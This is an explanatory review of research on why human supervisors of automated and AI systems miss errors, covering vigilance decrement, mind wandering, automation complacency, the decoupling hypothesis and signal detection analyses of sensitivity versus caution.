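# Why people who supervise automated and AI systems stop noticing: vigilance decrement, mind wandering and complacency

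## What supervising an automated system asks of a person

An automated system does nearly all of a job while its supervisor watches it, approves its actions or reviews its output. The supervisor has to notice when the system makes a mistake and step in. Pilots supervise autopilots, and control room operators supervise power stations. More and more office workers supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Psychologists and engineers have studied the supervisor's role since the Second World War because supervisors often miss errors, especially when errors are rare.

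Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. In the process plants she wrote about, the operator still had to check that the automatic controller was working and, when it was not, take over or fetch someone more experienced. A company installs the controller because it outperforms the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is performing well. Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", and making operators keep a log does not help much, because they can copy down readings without taking them in. Operators also lose skills they no longer use. Those who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must suddenly take over from a failing controller has no time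 to do so.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) questions this gloomy picture of the operator. It argues that specialists in the field treat variability in human performance as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. That is a fair point about how people handle a problem once they have noticed it, but it leaves open whether they will notice it.

### Mackworth's clock

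Bainbridge took her evidence on watching from a wartime problem. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, as the US National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mackworth first examined the operators' working conditions and then recreated their essential features in a laboratory.

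The result was the clock test, in which a six-inch pointer moved round a blank white face, one equal step every second. The watcher had to report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, counts 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. PsyToolkit, a website that offers a version of the test, says double jumps made up just over half a percent of all movements in the original, which fits the half-hour figure better. With either figure, the watcher saw about a hundred or more ordinary steps for each double jump.

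Over a two-hour watch, detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Shalev calls the early drop drastic; the National Academies chapter puts it at about 10 percent. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reprints curves from three laboratories. One group went from detecting roughly 85 percent of signals to 75, and the other two from around 70 to just above 50. All three groups still detected more than half the signals, so "humanly impossible" is too strong. But if a plant has only one fault in a year, even a one-in-four chance of missing it is serious.

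Mackworth also varied the conditions. People who had a 30-minute break after their first half hour recovered completely. Another group did the watch while waiting for a telephone message. Waiting lowered their detection overall, but their performance rose sharply when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder. A further group had a second display showing an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to be on high alert then and to expect more signals, but this made no difference. The telephone message was an interruption as well as an appeal, so it is unclear which improved performance, though the danger-zone result suggests that the appeal alone would have had little effect.

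It is unclear how well the clock test represents real control rooms. The National Academies chapter describes experiments in which Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours. Performance declined little or not at all, but people missed signals from start to finish.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

People detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. Researchers plot it against time on task, which is how long the person has worked without a break and may be what drives the decline. For example, a proofreader may miss a misspelling on page thirty that would be obvious in a single sentence. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance from arousal, the body's general state of wakefulness. Low arousal harms vigilance, but a proofreader who is wide awake can still miss the misspelling.

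*Mind wandering* is thinking about something unrelated to the task at hand, as when a reader reaches the end of a page and realizes they took in none of the last three paragraphs because they were imagining an argument with a colleague. People do it both deliberately and by accident, sometimes without knowing it. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) cites studies in which it took up 24 to 60 percent of people's time.

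*Automation complacency* means trusting an automated system so much that one checks it less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. A driver who no longer glances over the shoulder because the blind-spot light has always come on when it should may be complacent. Checking a very reliable device less often is sensible up to a point, so calling someone complacent requires showing that they went past that point.

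*Automation bias* is following an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself. For example, a driver follows a satellite navigation instruction to turn left, past a "road closed" sign. In practice, automation bias overlaps with complacency. The operators Gouraud and colleagues describe showed both when automation was on, because they looked at the underlying readings less often and accepted the automation's diagnosis.

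The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the slower and poorer response of people who must take over from automation that they were only monitoring. Someone who has followed a phone's directions across a strange city has this problem when the battery dies. Gouraud and colleagues give the example of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 that crashed in clear weather. The crew were focused on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. By the definition above, their minds had not wandered, because they were thinking hard about the aircraft, though about the wrong part of it.

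Accident and incident reports seldom separate failures of vigilance from over-reliance on automation. According to Gouraud and colleagues, Mosier and colleagues examined a NASA database of aviation incidents and found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 percent of the cases where they suspected over-reliance. It is rarely possible to tell from a report written after the event which came first.

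### Asking people what they were thinking

In 1952 the psychologist Brian Shackel took the clock test over several nights without sleep, and his scores did not get worse. The experimenters never asked him how he did it. According to Gizmodo, he explained years later that he had hardly been watching. He paced the room and counted the clicks, and when the pointer was one space ahead of his count, he pressed the button, usually within the 15 seconds the test allowed. Counting was tiring, but less so than sitting and staring.

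A button press shows that someone detected a signal, but not what they were thinking about. To learn that, researchers mostly use thought probes. The task stops at unpredictable moments, and participants report what they were thinking just before, either in their own words, on a rating scale, or by choosing among options such as "on task" and "something else". In *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021) prefer probes to the alternatives. With a questionnaire at the end, people have to remember and add up fleeting states. If they are told to signal whenever they notice their mind wandering, they have to monitor their own thoughts throughout the task.

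There is decent evidence that people's answers reflect whether their attention was on the task. They report more off-task thought in easy tasks than in hard ones, and more late in a task than early. They also make more errors and respond less evenly just before reporting it. Off-task reports are also associated with changes in pupil size and brain activity, and with errors that participants had not noticed. Kane and colleagues put weight on these findings because participants could hardly have produced them by guessing what the experimenter wanted.

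A probe cannot establish why something happened. People can say fairly well what is in their minds but are much worse at saying what put it there, so their answers about whether they drifted off deliberately are less reliable. A bigger problem is that the report comes after the performance, and people may infer from a mistake that their minds must have wandered. Polychroni, Konishi and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective Access or Retrospective Inference?*, gave 40 people false feedback on their performance. They were more likely to report mind wandering after being told they had made an error, regardless of how they had actually performed. The pattern held among 111 others when the experimenters instead secretly delayed the targets to change how well people thought they were doing. *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025) reaches a similar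 result by forcing real errors. The reports still have some value, but a correlation between misses and off-task reports becomes much harder to interpret.

Several smaller problems also distort these reports. Two of the three studies that varied the frequency of probes found fewer off-task reports when the probes came more often. The wording of a probe also affects the answers, and researchers have used nearly 70 variants. Some participants want to look good. In *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers*, self-reports agreed less well with a measure of lapses based on response speed among people who claimed socially desirable traits. Probes pose another problem for research on supervision because they interrupt the watch, and Mackworth's telephone message suggests that an interruption can restore some of the attention the probe is meant to measure.

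### Watching, approving and reviewing

*AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's essay, applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator monitors them and may intervene. "Monitors" can mean three different things, and the research is more relevant to some than to others.

One kind of supervision is watching a live process to catch errors before they do harm. Examples are a person who watches an AI agent fill in web forms, ready to press the stop button, and the driver of a car with "level 2" automation, which steers the car but still needs human supervision. The supervisor gets no signal for when to look. Of the kinds of supervision, this is the closest to the clock test.

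Approving single actions is different because the system stops and waits for the supervisor. An AI coding agent, for example, may request approval before running each command. The supervisor knows when to respond but may stop reading the requests. Security analysts do something similar when they review automated alerts about possible intrusions. Most of these alerts are false alarms, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

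Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, built a laboratory task of this kind. Twelve volunteers sat for about 90 minutes in front of a simplified cockpit display. Whenever the autopilot made a significant change to altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule and press one of two keys. The gaps between changes ran from 8 to 92 seconds, and people responded more slowly when changes had been less frequent. The sample was small, and the task was not purely one of approval. The volunteers also had to spot each change among constant small fluctuations, whereas a person approving permission requests on a screen does not have to search for them. The task therefore falls somewhere between approving and watching.

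Supervision can also mean reviewing finished work, such as a report or code that an AI agent has written. The reviewer can take time, go back and look things up, and an error stays on the page instead of vanishing after a second. Review is hard because of silent defects, which are errors that no alarm, failed test or visible fault reveals. Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983. If a computer makes a decision because human judgement is not adequate to make it, the person checking can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable, and a wrong answer may look acceptable too. The most similar everyday task is proofreading, while the clock test resembles review only loosely.

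### Three explanations for one missed signal

Suppose a supervisor fifty minutes into a shift misses a fault that was plainly visible on the screen. According to the decoupling hypothesis, the supervisor's mind had wandered, and mind wandering is sustained by detaching attention from the senses, so the supervisor took in little of their surroundings. Other researchers attribute the miss to the fifty minutes of monitoring, which had worn the supervisor down or changed how much evidence they wanted before responding. On the complacency account, the supervisor was checking less because the system had seldom failed and they had come to trust it.

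The number of missed signals doesn't show why a person missed them. *The vigilance decrement* points out that someone who stops attending for a while produces neither correct detections nor false alarms, so their totals are hard to tell apart from those of someone who has become both less sharp and more cautious. The review lists falling asleep, looking away and daydreaming as ways people stop attending.

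The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict about breaks. If the length of the watch causes misses, a break should help whatever the system's record, but trust built over months without a failure should outlast a short break. It is also unclear whether off-task thought causes misses or just occurs in people who are already tired or bored. Complacency and mind wandering may not even be rival explanations. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that trust frees attention, which then goes to unrelated thoughts, but they allow that the influence could run the other way. The evidence comes from studies of clock watching, cockpits and cars. No published study seems to have measured mind wandering in people who supervise AI agents, so we can only infer how much of this evidence applies to someone approving an agent's commands or reading its finished code.

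## The view that a wandering mind stops taking in its surroundings

The psychologists Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler are the best-known defenders of the decoupling hypothesis. In a 2011 review, *Meta-awareness, perceptual decoupling and the wandering mind*, they and their colleagues argue that while someone is absorbed in an unrelated thought, the brain often does less to process information from their surroundings.

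### What is supposed to cause what

On the decoupling account, the mind wanders first and perception weakens as a result. Suppose a control room operator starts thinking about a holiday. The operator keeps the thought going with limited mental resources that would otherwise go to the gauges, and also damps down incoming sights and sounds. Less of what reaches the eyes and ears gets any further, so the operator notices less and later remembers less. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* describes this damping as a way to stop outside events from interfering with the train of thought.

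On the decoupling account, people take in little once their thoughts leave the task, even if the job is exciting. An operator on a quiet night shift takes in plenty as long as their mind is on the gauges. Dullness matters because it makes the mind more likely to wander. This is easily confused with the looser claim that dull monitoring by itself makes people retain little, which would mean that the operator takes in little no matter what they are thinking about.

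The looser claim has some support. *Bore me (not)* used thought probes to measure boredom and mind wandering while people looked at pictures, and found that boredom impaired their later recognition of the pictures. But feeling bored is not the same as having a dull task, and bored people's minds often wander.

Some of the evidence for decoupling fits either claim. Schooler and colleagues cite the pupil's brief widening in response to events in a task. In tasks that do not need constant attention, this response is smaller and people's minds wander more. But such tasks are also duller, so the task itself might cause the smaller response. Comparing different moments within one task is more informative, because the task stays the same while people's thoughts change.

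Researchers also disagree about whether mind wandering uses mental control or shows a lack of it. It should use control if people have to sustain a thought and shut out their surroundings. Schooler and colleagues describe a brain-scanning experiment by Christoff and colleagues in which people pressed a key for every digit except 3. When people reported off-task thoughts, the default mode network, a set of brain areas that stay active when a person has no task to do, was more active. So were areas that normally help to control attention. Schooler and colleagues suggest that these control areas help to build a detailed train of thought, and leave open whether they also dampen the processing of surroundings. The idea that people shut out their surroundings in order to keep thinking is probably the least tested part of the hypothesis.

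### Brain responses to sights and sounds

The most direct evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. The response to a single flash or beep is hard to see, so researchers average the responses to many of them, and the average has a series of peaks. P1 is a positive peak within about 100 milliseconds of seeing something, and N1 is an early negative peak, which these studies mostly measure after sounds. Both reflect early stages of perception. P3, a positive peak at around 300 milliseconds, reflects how much the person updates what they are holding in mind, or how much mental effort they give the event.

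Smallwood and colleagues put thought probes into the digit task and found that P3 was smaller when people reported off-task thoughts. According to *Mind Wandering Influences EEG Signal in Complex Multimodal Environments*, Kam and colleagues found that P1 and N1 shrank as well, including in response to stimuli unrelated to the task. Kam and colleagues got similar results with people estimating time intervals, and Baldwin and colleagues with people driving a monotonous route. A loss of interest in the task could explain the smaller P3, but it would not obviously explain why responses to irrelevant sights and sounds changed.

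The average of many brain responses can have a smaller peak even when each response is full size, because responses that arrive at slightly different times partly cancel out. *Mind wandering perspective on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* reports that during mind wandering the brain's response in the first 50 to 150 milliseconds after a visual stimulus is also less consistent in its timing. "Damping" may therefore be too simple a description, though in either case the brain is following the stimulus less closely.

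In an experiment that Schooler and colleagues also review, Barron and colleagues had people watch for a rare target among frequent ordinary items and equally rare distractors. Those who said afterwards that their minds had wandered a lot had weaker responses to both the targets and the distractors. This is evidence against the idea that people whose minds wander are just easy to distract, because easily distracted people should have responded more strongly to the distractors. But the experiment compared different people, and the frequent wanderers may have differed in other ways, such as how well they had slept.

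EEG also picks up continuous rhythms. The alpha rhythm, at roughly 8 to 14 cycles per second, tends to get stronger over the visual areas when people ignore something they can see, so it may be a sign that the brain is suppressing input. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* calls stronger alpha the most common EEG finding in mind wandering, though not every study agrees. Gouraud and colleagues are too confident in concluding that the brain is actively inhibiting its own sensory processing. Dias Da Silva-van Riel, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting consciousness*, found that alpha rose across the whole scalp, not just over the visual areas, before people reported mind wandering. Slower rhythms typical of sleep can also get stronger, so some of the change during a long, monotonous task may be due to drowsiness.

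The results also depend on the task and on the kind of thought. *Effects of task context on EEG correlates of mind-wandering* compared brain measures across different tasks and found only "mixed support" for decoupling. Researchers have also shown people a flickering image and measured how strongly the brain follows the flicker. According to *The steady state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) tracks “sticky” thinking*, this response changes with thoughts that people find hard to let go of, but not with mind wandering in general. A passing thought about lunch may interfere much less with a supervisor's monitoring than a worry they cannot shake off.

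It is also unclear how early the damping begins. *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, a 2026 review by Shelat and Schooler, describes an experiment in which Kam and colleagues showed people pictures of hands, some of them in painful situations such as being caught in a drawer. People whose minds had wandered rated the painful pictures as less painful, but their ratings of the neutral pictures did not change. Their brains' earliest responses to a hand in pain were the same as when they were on task. Only the later responses were weaker, at the stage where people normally register that a picture is upsetting. A supervisor whose mind has wandered might similarly see a warning light but fail to grasp that it matters.

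### Missed targets and late responses

Mind wandering was also linked to missed signals in *Straying off course* (Dias Da Silva-van Riel and Postma, 2021), which tested people on a task about as dull as Mackworth's clock. According to the doctoral thesis *Grounded or in flight*, people had to keep a mouse cursor on a bouncing ball for about an hour and click quickly whenever the ball turned red. They also answered probes about whether their minds had wandered and how deeply. When their minds had wandered, they missed more of the red balls and were slower to click on the others, and the cursor strayed further from the ball. Dias Da Silva-van Riel and colleagues used a similar task with EEG and found a smaller P3 to the rare targets before reports of mind wandering.

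The deeper people said their minds had wandered, the worse they tracked the ball. Dias Da Silva-van Riel and Postma take this as a sign that decoupling comes in degrees. Partial decoupling would help explain why people can daydream while driving and mostly stay on the road. But Shelat and Schooler note that drivers who report mind wandering brake more slowly when something sudden happens.

But someone who clicks late may have seen the target on time and been slow to move. Vogelgesang, Reichert and colleagues (2020), in *Early Shift of Attention Is Not Regulated by Mind Wandering*, tracked people's eyes to separate slow seeing from slow movement. Their 22 participants looked for a particular drawing in a display of 24 drawings, 750 times in all, and on a third of the trials rated how much they had been thinking about the task. When their minds had wandered, they pressed the key later, but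 their eyes reached the target just as fast and they were just as accurate. Vogelgesang and colleagues conclude that mind wandering slows the key press but does not affect early shifts of attention.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the decoupling hypothesis. The target changed from trial to trial, so people had to remember it and compare it with what was on the screen. Someone who had stopped taking in the screen could not have done that. But the eye-movement analysis left out the trials that people got wrong, when decoupling should have been strongest. People also started a new search every few seconds, which gave their minds less chance to drift than an hour of following a ball, and only about 17 percent of their ratings were clearly off task. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who have to keep acting than about people who only watch.

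A supervisor who realized that their mind had wandered could go back and check what they had missed, but people often do not realize it. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read for 45 minutes and pressed a key whenever they caught their mind wandering. They caught themselves about four times, yet they were still off task at about 15 percent of the thought probes, which asked whether their mind was wandering. In other studies, unnoticed lapses were associated with worse reading comprehension, and with more key presses that people should have withheld, than noticed lapses were. Schooler and colleagues suggest that mind wandering may occupy the brain areas needed to notice it. Alcohol increases mind wandering and also makes people less likely to catch it.

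### What people remember afterwards

Supervisors need to remember earlier readings as well as notice current ones, because many faults show up only as a change. An operator who did not take in the pressure at two o'clock cannot tell at half past two that it has risen.

Shelat and Schooler report that Marome and colleagues found people were less likely to recognize words and pictures they had encountered while their minds were wandering. Studies like this rely on people's reports of their own thoughts, and false feedback can sway those reports. *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers* partly avoids this problem by using response speed. Its 58 participants pressed a key on every trial of a monotonous task. A computer interrupted them when their last three responses had been unusually fast or slow, and sometimes asked which colors had just been on the screen and where. Participants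 remembered less when they had been responding unusually fast, probably because they were pressing the key out of habit. Unusually fast responses also predicted reports of mind wandering.

*The veil of distraction* (Shelat, Marome and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed memory results. In its first experiment, 60 students studied 24 photographs of scenes online, for 15 seconds each. They knew that a test was coming but not what kind. Half saw scenes that people generally find easy to remember, and half saw scenes that people tend to forget. Six times while studying, they answered a probe about what they were thinking. After a number-memory task, they looked at 48 scenes, half of them new, and judged whether they had seen each one before.

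The odds of failing to recognize a scene were about 2.6 times as high when the student had been off task. Odds ratios tend to make differences sound larger than the probabilities do. In a fuller model in the same paper, which allows for how memorable the scenes were, a typical student would miss about 6 percent of the memorable scenes when on task and 13 percent when off task, and about 13 and 26 percent of the forgettable ones. So mind wandering roughly doubled the misses, but students still recognized most of what they had seen while their minds were elsewhere. They had 15 seconds with each scene, which is long enough to drift off and come back. A supervisor would not have time to do that with a signal that lasts one second.

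Students whose minds wandered more were worse at telling old scenes from new ones (a rank correlation of −0.32), but they were no more or less inclined to call a scene old. This suggests that their memories were weaker, not that they were more cautious about answering. A student's answer at a probe was related about equally strongly to their memory for each of the two scenes before it. This could mean that episodes of mind wandering last half a minute, or that the probes partly picked out students who were less engaged throughout. If the latter is true, momentary decoupling is not the whole explanation.

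The second experiment tested recall, which is harder than recognition because there is no picture to prompt the memory. To encourage mind wandering, the experimenters first had people list everything they had to do in the next five days. The 39 people in the analysis then studied six scenes and rated, from 0 to 100, how far their thoughts had strayed during each one. Later they drew the scenes from memory with colored pencils, then copied them with the pictures in front of them. Each memory score was the number of objects in the drawing from memory divided by the number in the copy, so people who drew badly were not at a disadvantage. Three raters who didn't know the research question decided which objects were in each drawing, and they agreed closely.

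Memory scores fell by about 0.16 percentage points for each point on the scale, or 16 percentage points between fully on task and fully off task, though the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 2 to 30 points. The drop was clear for memorable scenes and negligible for forgettable ones, but the difference between the two kinds of scene narrowly missed statistical significance, and Shelat and colleagues say it needs replication. *In sight, out of mind* found a similar gradual decline in people's memory for where things had been.

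Some off-task thoughts may even help memory. Shelat and Schooler distinguish thoughts triggered by something in the task, as when a photo of a supermarket reminds someone of their shopping list, from thoughts with no obvious trigger. When people had processed the material only superficially, triggered thoughts went with better memory for it, perhaps because they linked it to something the person already knew. An operator who sees a valve and starts thinking about a plant where they used to work might likewise remember the valve quite well.

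People can also learn from things they seem to be ignoring. Shelat and Schooler describe two recent experiments in which targets appeared in a partly predictable order. In one, people were less accurate when their minds wandered but seemed to learn the hidden pattern more efficiently. The other found a similar benefit for learning. The benefit is uncertain, because older experiments with different tasks found that mind wandering harmed learning or made no difference. If it is real, the brain must still take in a good deal while the mind wanders.

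An experiment by Mooneyham and Schooler, described in the same review, supports decoupling. When someone sees a word repeatedly, it seems to lose its meaning and stops helping them judge whether a second word is related to it. This happened to people who were on task, but when their minds had wandered, the repeated word kept helping, apparently because they had not been processing every repetition. General tiredness would not easily explain this, because a tired person should do worse at everything, whereas mind wandering was an advantage here.

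### How a small miss grows

Smallwood and colleagues proposed the *cascade model* of inattention to explain how small misses can add up to a serious misunderstanding. As Gouraud and colleagues explain it, a person whose mind is wandering processes their surroundings only superficially, so they miss details they need for their situation model, which is their mental picture of what is going on and why. A poor situation model makes new events harder to understand and less able to hold the person's attention, so their mind wanders more and the model gets worse.

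Much of the support comes from studies of reading. In one study that Schooler and colleagues review, people read all of *Sense and Sensibility* while a device tracked their eyes. Readers normally look longer at rare words than at common ones, but this difference was smaller when their minds had wandered, so their eyes were moving along the lines without responding much to the words. Other experiments found that people whose minds wandered did not take in enough detail about a story to draw the right inferences from it. Smallwood also planted errors in a text, ranging from made-up words to statements that contradicted the rest, and found that the effect of mind wandering on eye movements depended on the kind of error.

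Gouraud and colleagues apply the model to supervisors, whose understanding of the system also depends on what they noticed earlier. They mention the crash at Mont Sainte-Odile in France, where the pilots selected the wrong units for their descent and came down far more steeply than they intended. The unit appeared on the selection button but not on the display. The crash shows how dangerous it can be to misunderstand what a system is doing, but it is not evidence that the pilots' minds had wandered.

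The cascade is more plausible when supervisors can make sense of a system's present state only if they know how it came about. Similarly, a reader who misses a sentence in chapter two may be confused until chapter ten. But an operator whose mind wanders for a minute can still read the current pressure from a gauge, and if that is all they need to know, the lapse does no lasting harm.

### Trust and working memory

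The cascade model explains how mind wandering impairs performance, but not why supervisors of reliable machines should be especially prone to it. In 2017 Gouraud and colleagues proposed an answer based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at once. Monitoring a system takes up some of this capacity because the supervisor must remember recent readings and compare them with what should be happening. Unrelated thoughts also take up capacity, and if they fill it, the supervisor loses track of the system.

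Complacent supervisors trust a system and so devote less working memory to watching it. On this proposal, unrelated thoughts soon take up the freed capacity. Gouraud and colleagues add that a long watch reduces the total capacity available, so a tired supervisor runs out sooner. Trust, fatigue and mind wandering would then all affect the same limited capacity, which could explain why accident reports so rarely separate them.

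This proposal allows for all three causes, which is a weakness because it can then explain almost any missed signal. As evidence, Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which people's minds tended to wander before they did badly on a working-memory task. That fits the idea that unrelated thoughts crowd out the task, but it doesn't test the role of trust, because those people had no machine to rely on. Experiments with simulated autopilots come closer to testing it. Shelat and Schooler make a related argument that AI and automation leave people with less to do and so give their minds more room to wander, even when they are supposed to be catching the system's errors. They call on researchers to include mind wandering in models of how people work with machines.

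If unrelated thoughts do harm by filling working memory, people with more working memory should be able to daydream a little and still keep track of the system, which researchers could test fairly easily. In both of their experiments, Shelat and colleagues measured how many digits people could hold in mind, and in the second they also measured how many visual items. Neither measure predicted how well people remembered the scenes. But the researchers did not report whether mind wandering did less harm to people with larger capacities, which is what the proposal implies.

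## The view that watching wears people out or changes when they respond

Gouraud and colleagues assumed that a long watch leaves people with less mental capacity. Many vigilance researchers agree, and some think this is why people miss more signals as a watch goes on, whatever they are thinking about. Others believe that capacity stays the same but people put less of it into the task. Some of these accounts treat mind wandering as the cause of the decline in detection, while others treat it as a side effect or leave it out.

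### Five accounts of the decline

Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman, Gerald Matthews and William Helton are among the main defenders of *resource depletion*. On their account, watching is hard work even when little happens, because the watcher has to check every event. Checking drains a limited supply of processing resources faster than it can recover, and the watcher gets worse at telling signals from other events. Helton and Russell (2015) stress that these are specific resources for executive processing, not willpower, and they expect steeper declines in tasks that load working memory.

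People find watching tiring and stressful, which is hard to explain if the task demands too little of them. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* cites studies in which blood flow in the brain slowed as performance fell, and suggests that the resource that runs low is glycogen, a store of fuel in the cells that support neurons. But low blood sugar does not reliably impair sustained attention. Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that glycogen might make up for the missing sugar, and add that nobody has established whether fuel plays a causal role.

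Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed nearly the opposite. In their *mindlessness* account, the task is so monotonous that people stop engaging with it and respond out of habit. Robertson's group introduced the digit task described earlier to detect these responses, but it may be a poor test of vigilance. According to *The vigilance decrement*, Bedi, Russell and Helton linked errors in the digit task to people being too ready to press, and thought the digits were too easy to tell apart.

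Mindlessness theory does not explain why people have more off-task thoughts as a watch goes on. *Mind-wandering theory* adds that attention moves from the dull task to those thoughts.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek tried to reconcile the two camps in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They hold that the total amount of attention stays constant, that the mind drifts toward its own concerns by default, and that people need executive control to keep attention on a task. This control weakens over time. Suppose a task needs 60 percent of an operator's attention. At first the operator gives it 90 percent and daydreams with the rest. Half an hour later the operator gives it 60 percent and still performs well. If daydreaming then takes up more attention, the operator misses more signals. This would also explain why people can let their minds wander in easy tasks with little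 harm to their performance, as Seli and colleagues (2018) describe.

This account's weak point is its explanation of why executive control would fade if mental resources don't run out. Thomson and colleagues suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how rare signals are, an explanation Hemmerich and colleagues find rather abstract. The evidence that control fades is also weak. One study found a small correlation between people's declines in detection and in executive control, and another found no decline in control.

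Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a possible reason in 2013. On their *opportunity-cost* account, people constantly, and usually unconsciously, weigh the value of continuing a task against the value of using their attention elsewhere. An operator who has seen nothing unusual for an hour gains little by looking at the gauges again, so planning the weekend becomes more appealing.

Of these accounts, mind-wandering theory and resource control theory treat off-task thought as a direct cause of the decrement. Martínez-Pérez (2021) describes the idea as a transfer of resources to mind wandering, which then consumes them. On the opportunity-cost account, daydreaming is one of the things an operator may turn to instead of the task, and picking up a phone is another. On mindlessness theory, the decrement can occur without off-task thoughts. Depletion theory seems to imply that these thoughts should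 become rarer, because they draw on the same shrinking supply of resources as the task. Yet they become more common, and *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links this trend to worsening performance. A depletion theorist could reply that people start to daydream once they are too drained to keep up with the task.

### Sensitivity, response criterion and lapses

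To test these accounts, researchers need to know what changes in watchers when they detect fewer signals. Since the early 1960s, researchers have mostly used *signal detection theory*, which separately measures how well people can tell a signal from noise and how willing they are to report one.

Suppose an operator is watching a pressure gauge whose needle always trembles. A typical tremble moves the needle by one unit (one standard deviation) and a fault pushes it up by two, so the operator's *sensitivity* is 2. The needle sometimes rises that far by chance, and a fault sometimes coincides with a downward tremble, so the operator cannot always be right. They report a fault whenever the needle passes a certain height, called their *response criterion*. If they set it at 1, halfway between the average normal reading and the average reading during a fault, they catch 84 percent of faults and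 raise a false alarm on 16 percent of normal readings.

An hour later, the operator catches only 69 percent of faults. They may have become more cautious or less able to read the needle, or they may be having *attentional lapses*, in which they take in nothing from the gauge. The last column of the table covers a fault large enough to move the needle by five trembles.

| What has changed | Faults caught | False alarms | Very large faults caught |
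|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the watch) | 84% | 16% | over 99% |
| Threshold has risen from 1 to 1.5 | 69% | 7% | over 99% |
| Sensitivity has fallen from 2 to 1.5 | 69% | 16% | over 99% |
| Operator is mentally absent 18% of the time | 69% | 13% | 82% |

Only an operator whose attention has lapsed misses obvious faults. This makes lapses the most worrying of the three for safety, and the closest to what the decoupling hypothesis describes.

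False alarms help to distinguish the three cases, but they are not enough. A researcher who applied the standard formulas to the absent operator's hit rate of 69 percent and false alarm rate of 13 percent would wrongly conclude that sensitivity had dropped from 2 to about 1.6 and that the operator had become more cautious.

A stricter criterion can be sensible. If one reading in a hundred is a fault and the operator only wants to be right as often as possible, the best threshold is about 3.3, at which they would catch only one fault in ten. Real supervisors should set it much lower, because missing a fault is usually far worse than checking a false alarm, but laboratory volunteers have less reason to do so.

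Volunteers may therefore become more cautious simply because they learn how rare signals are, even without exhaustion or mind wandering. Craig argued that people at first expect too many signals and gradually report fewer, until their reports are about as frequent as the signals. *The vigilance decrement* says that Craig's analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this.

### The dispute over sensitivity

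Depletion theory predicts that sensitivity falls, but researchers have disagreed about this ever since they first measured it. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory reported that watchers became more cautious about reporting a signal but no less sensitive. The same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched a clock hand for brief pauses. By 1977 John Swets, who helped to develop signal detection theory, had reviewed dozens of studies. He concluded that watchers consistently became more cautious, while their sensitivity usually stayed the same and, when it fell, dropped by around 20 percent.

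Parasuraman thought the answer depended on the task. In the studies he reviewed, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He tested this with sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people listened for a tone within a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Everyone became more cautious, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had to remember the loudness while sounds came at the faster rate. This was good evidence for depletion, because that group had the most to process. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that did not combine fast events with a standard held in memory.

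Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many of these drops in sensitivity were illusory. In an easy task, people raise almost no false alarms even at the start. If a watcher with a sensitivity of 4 raises their threshold from 3 to 3.5, hits fall from 84 to 69 percent, while false alarms over 500 ordinary events go from perhaps one to none. Because false alarms barely change, the fall in hits looks like a loss of sensitivity, though the watcher has only become more cautious.

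The researchers tested the idea by asking people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included lures, such as animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers analyzed all the words together, sensitivity seemed to fall. When they compared the targets only with the lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

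Fraulini and colleagues defended resource theory against this argument in *A critical examination* (2017). *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier literature, and considers it unwarranted to rule out sensitivity losses in every kind of watch. But Skinner and Giesbrecht point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the usual tasks still produce too few false alarms to measure sensitivity and criterion reliably.

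### Separating the three with psychometric curves

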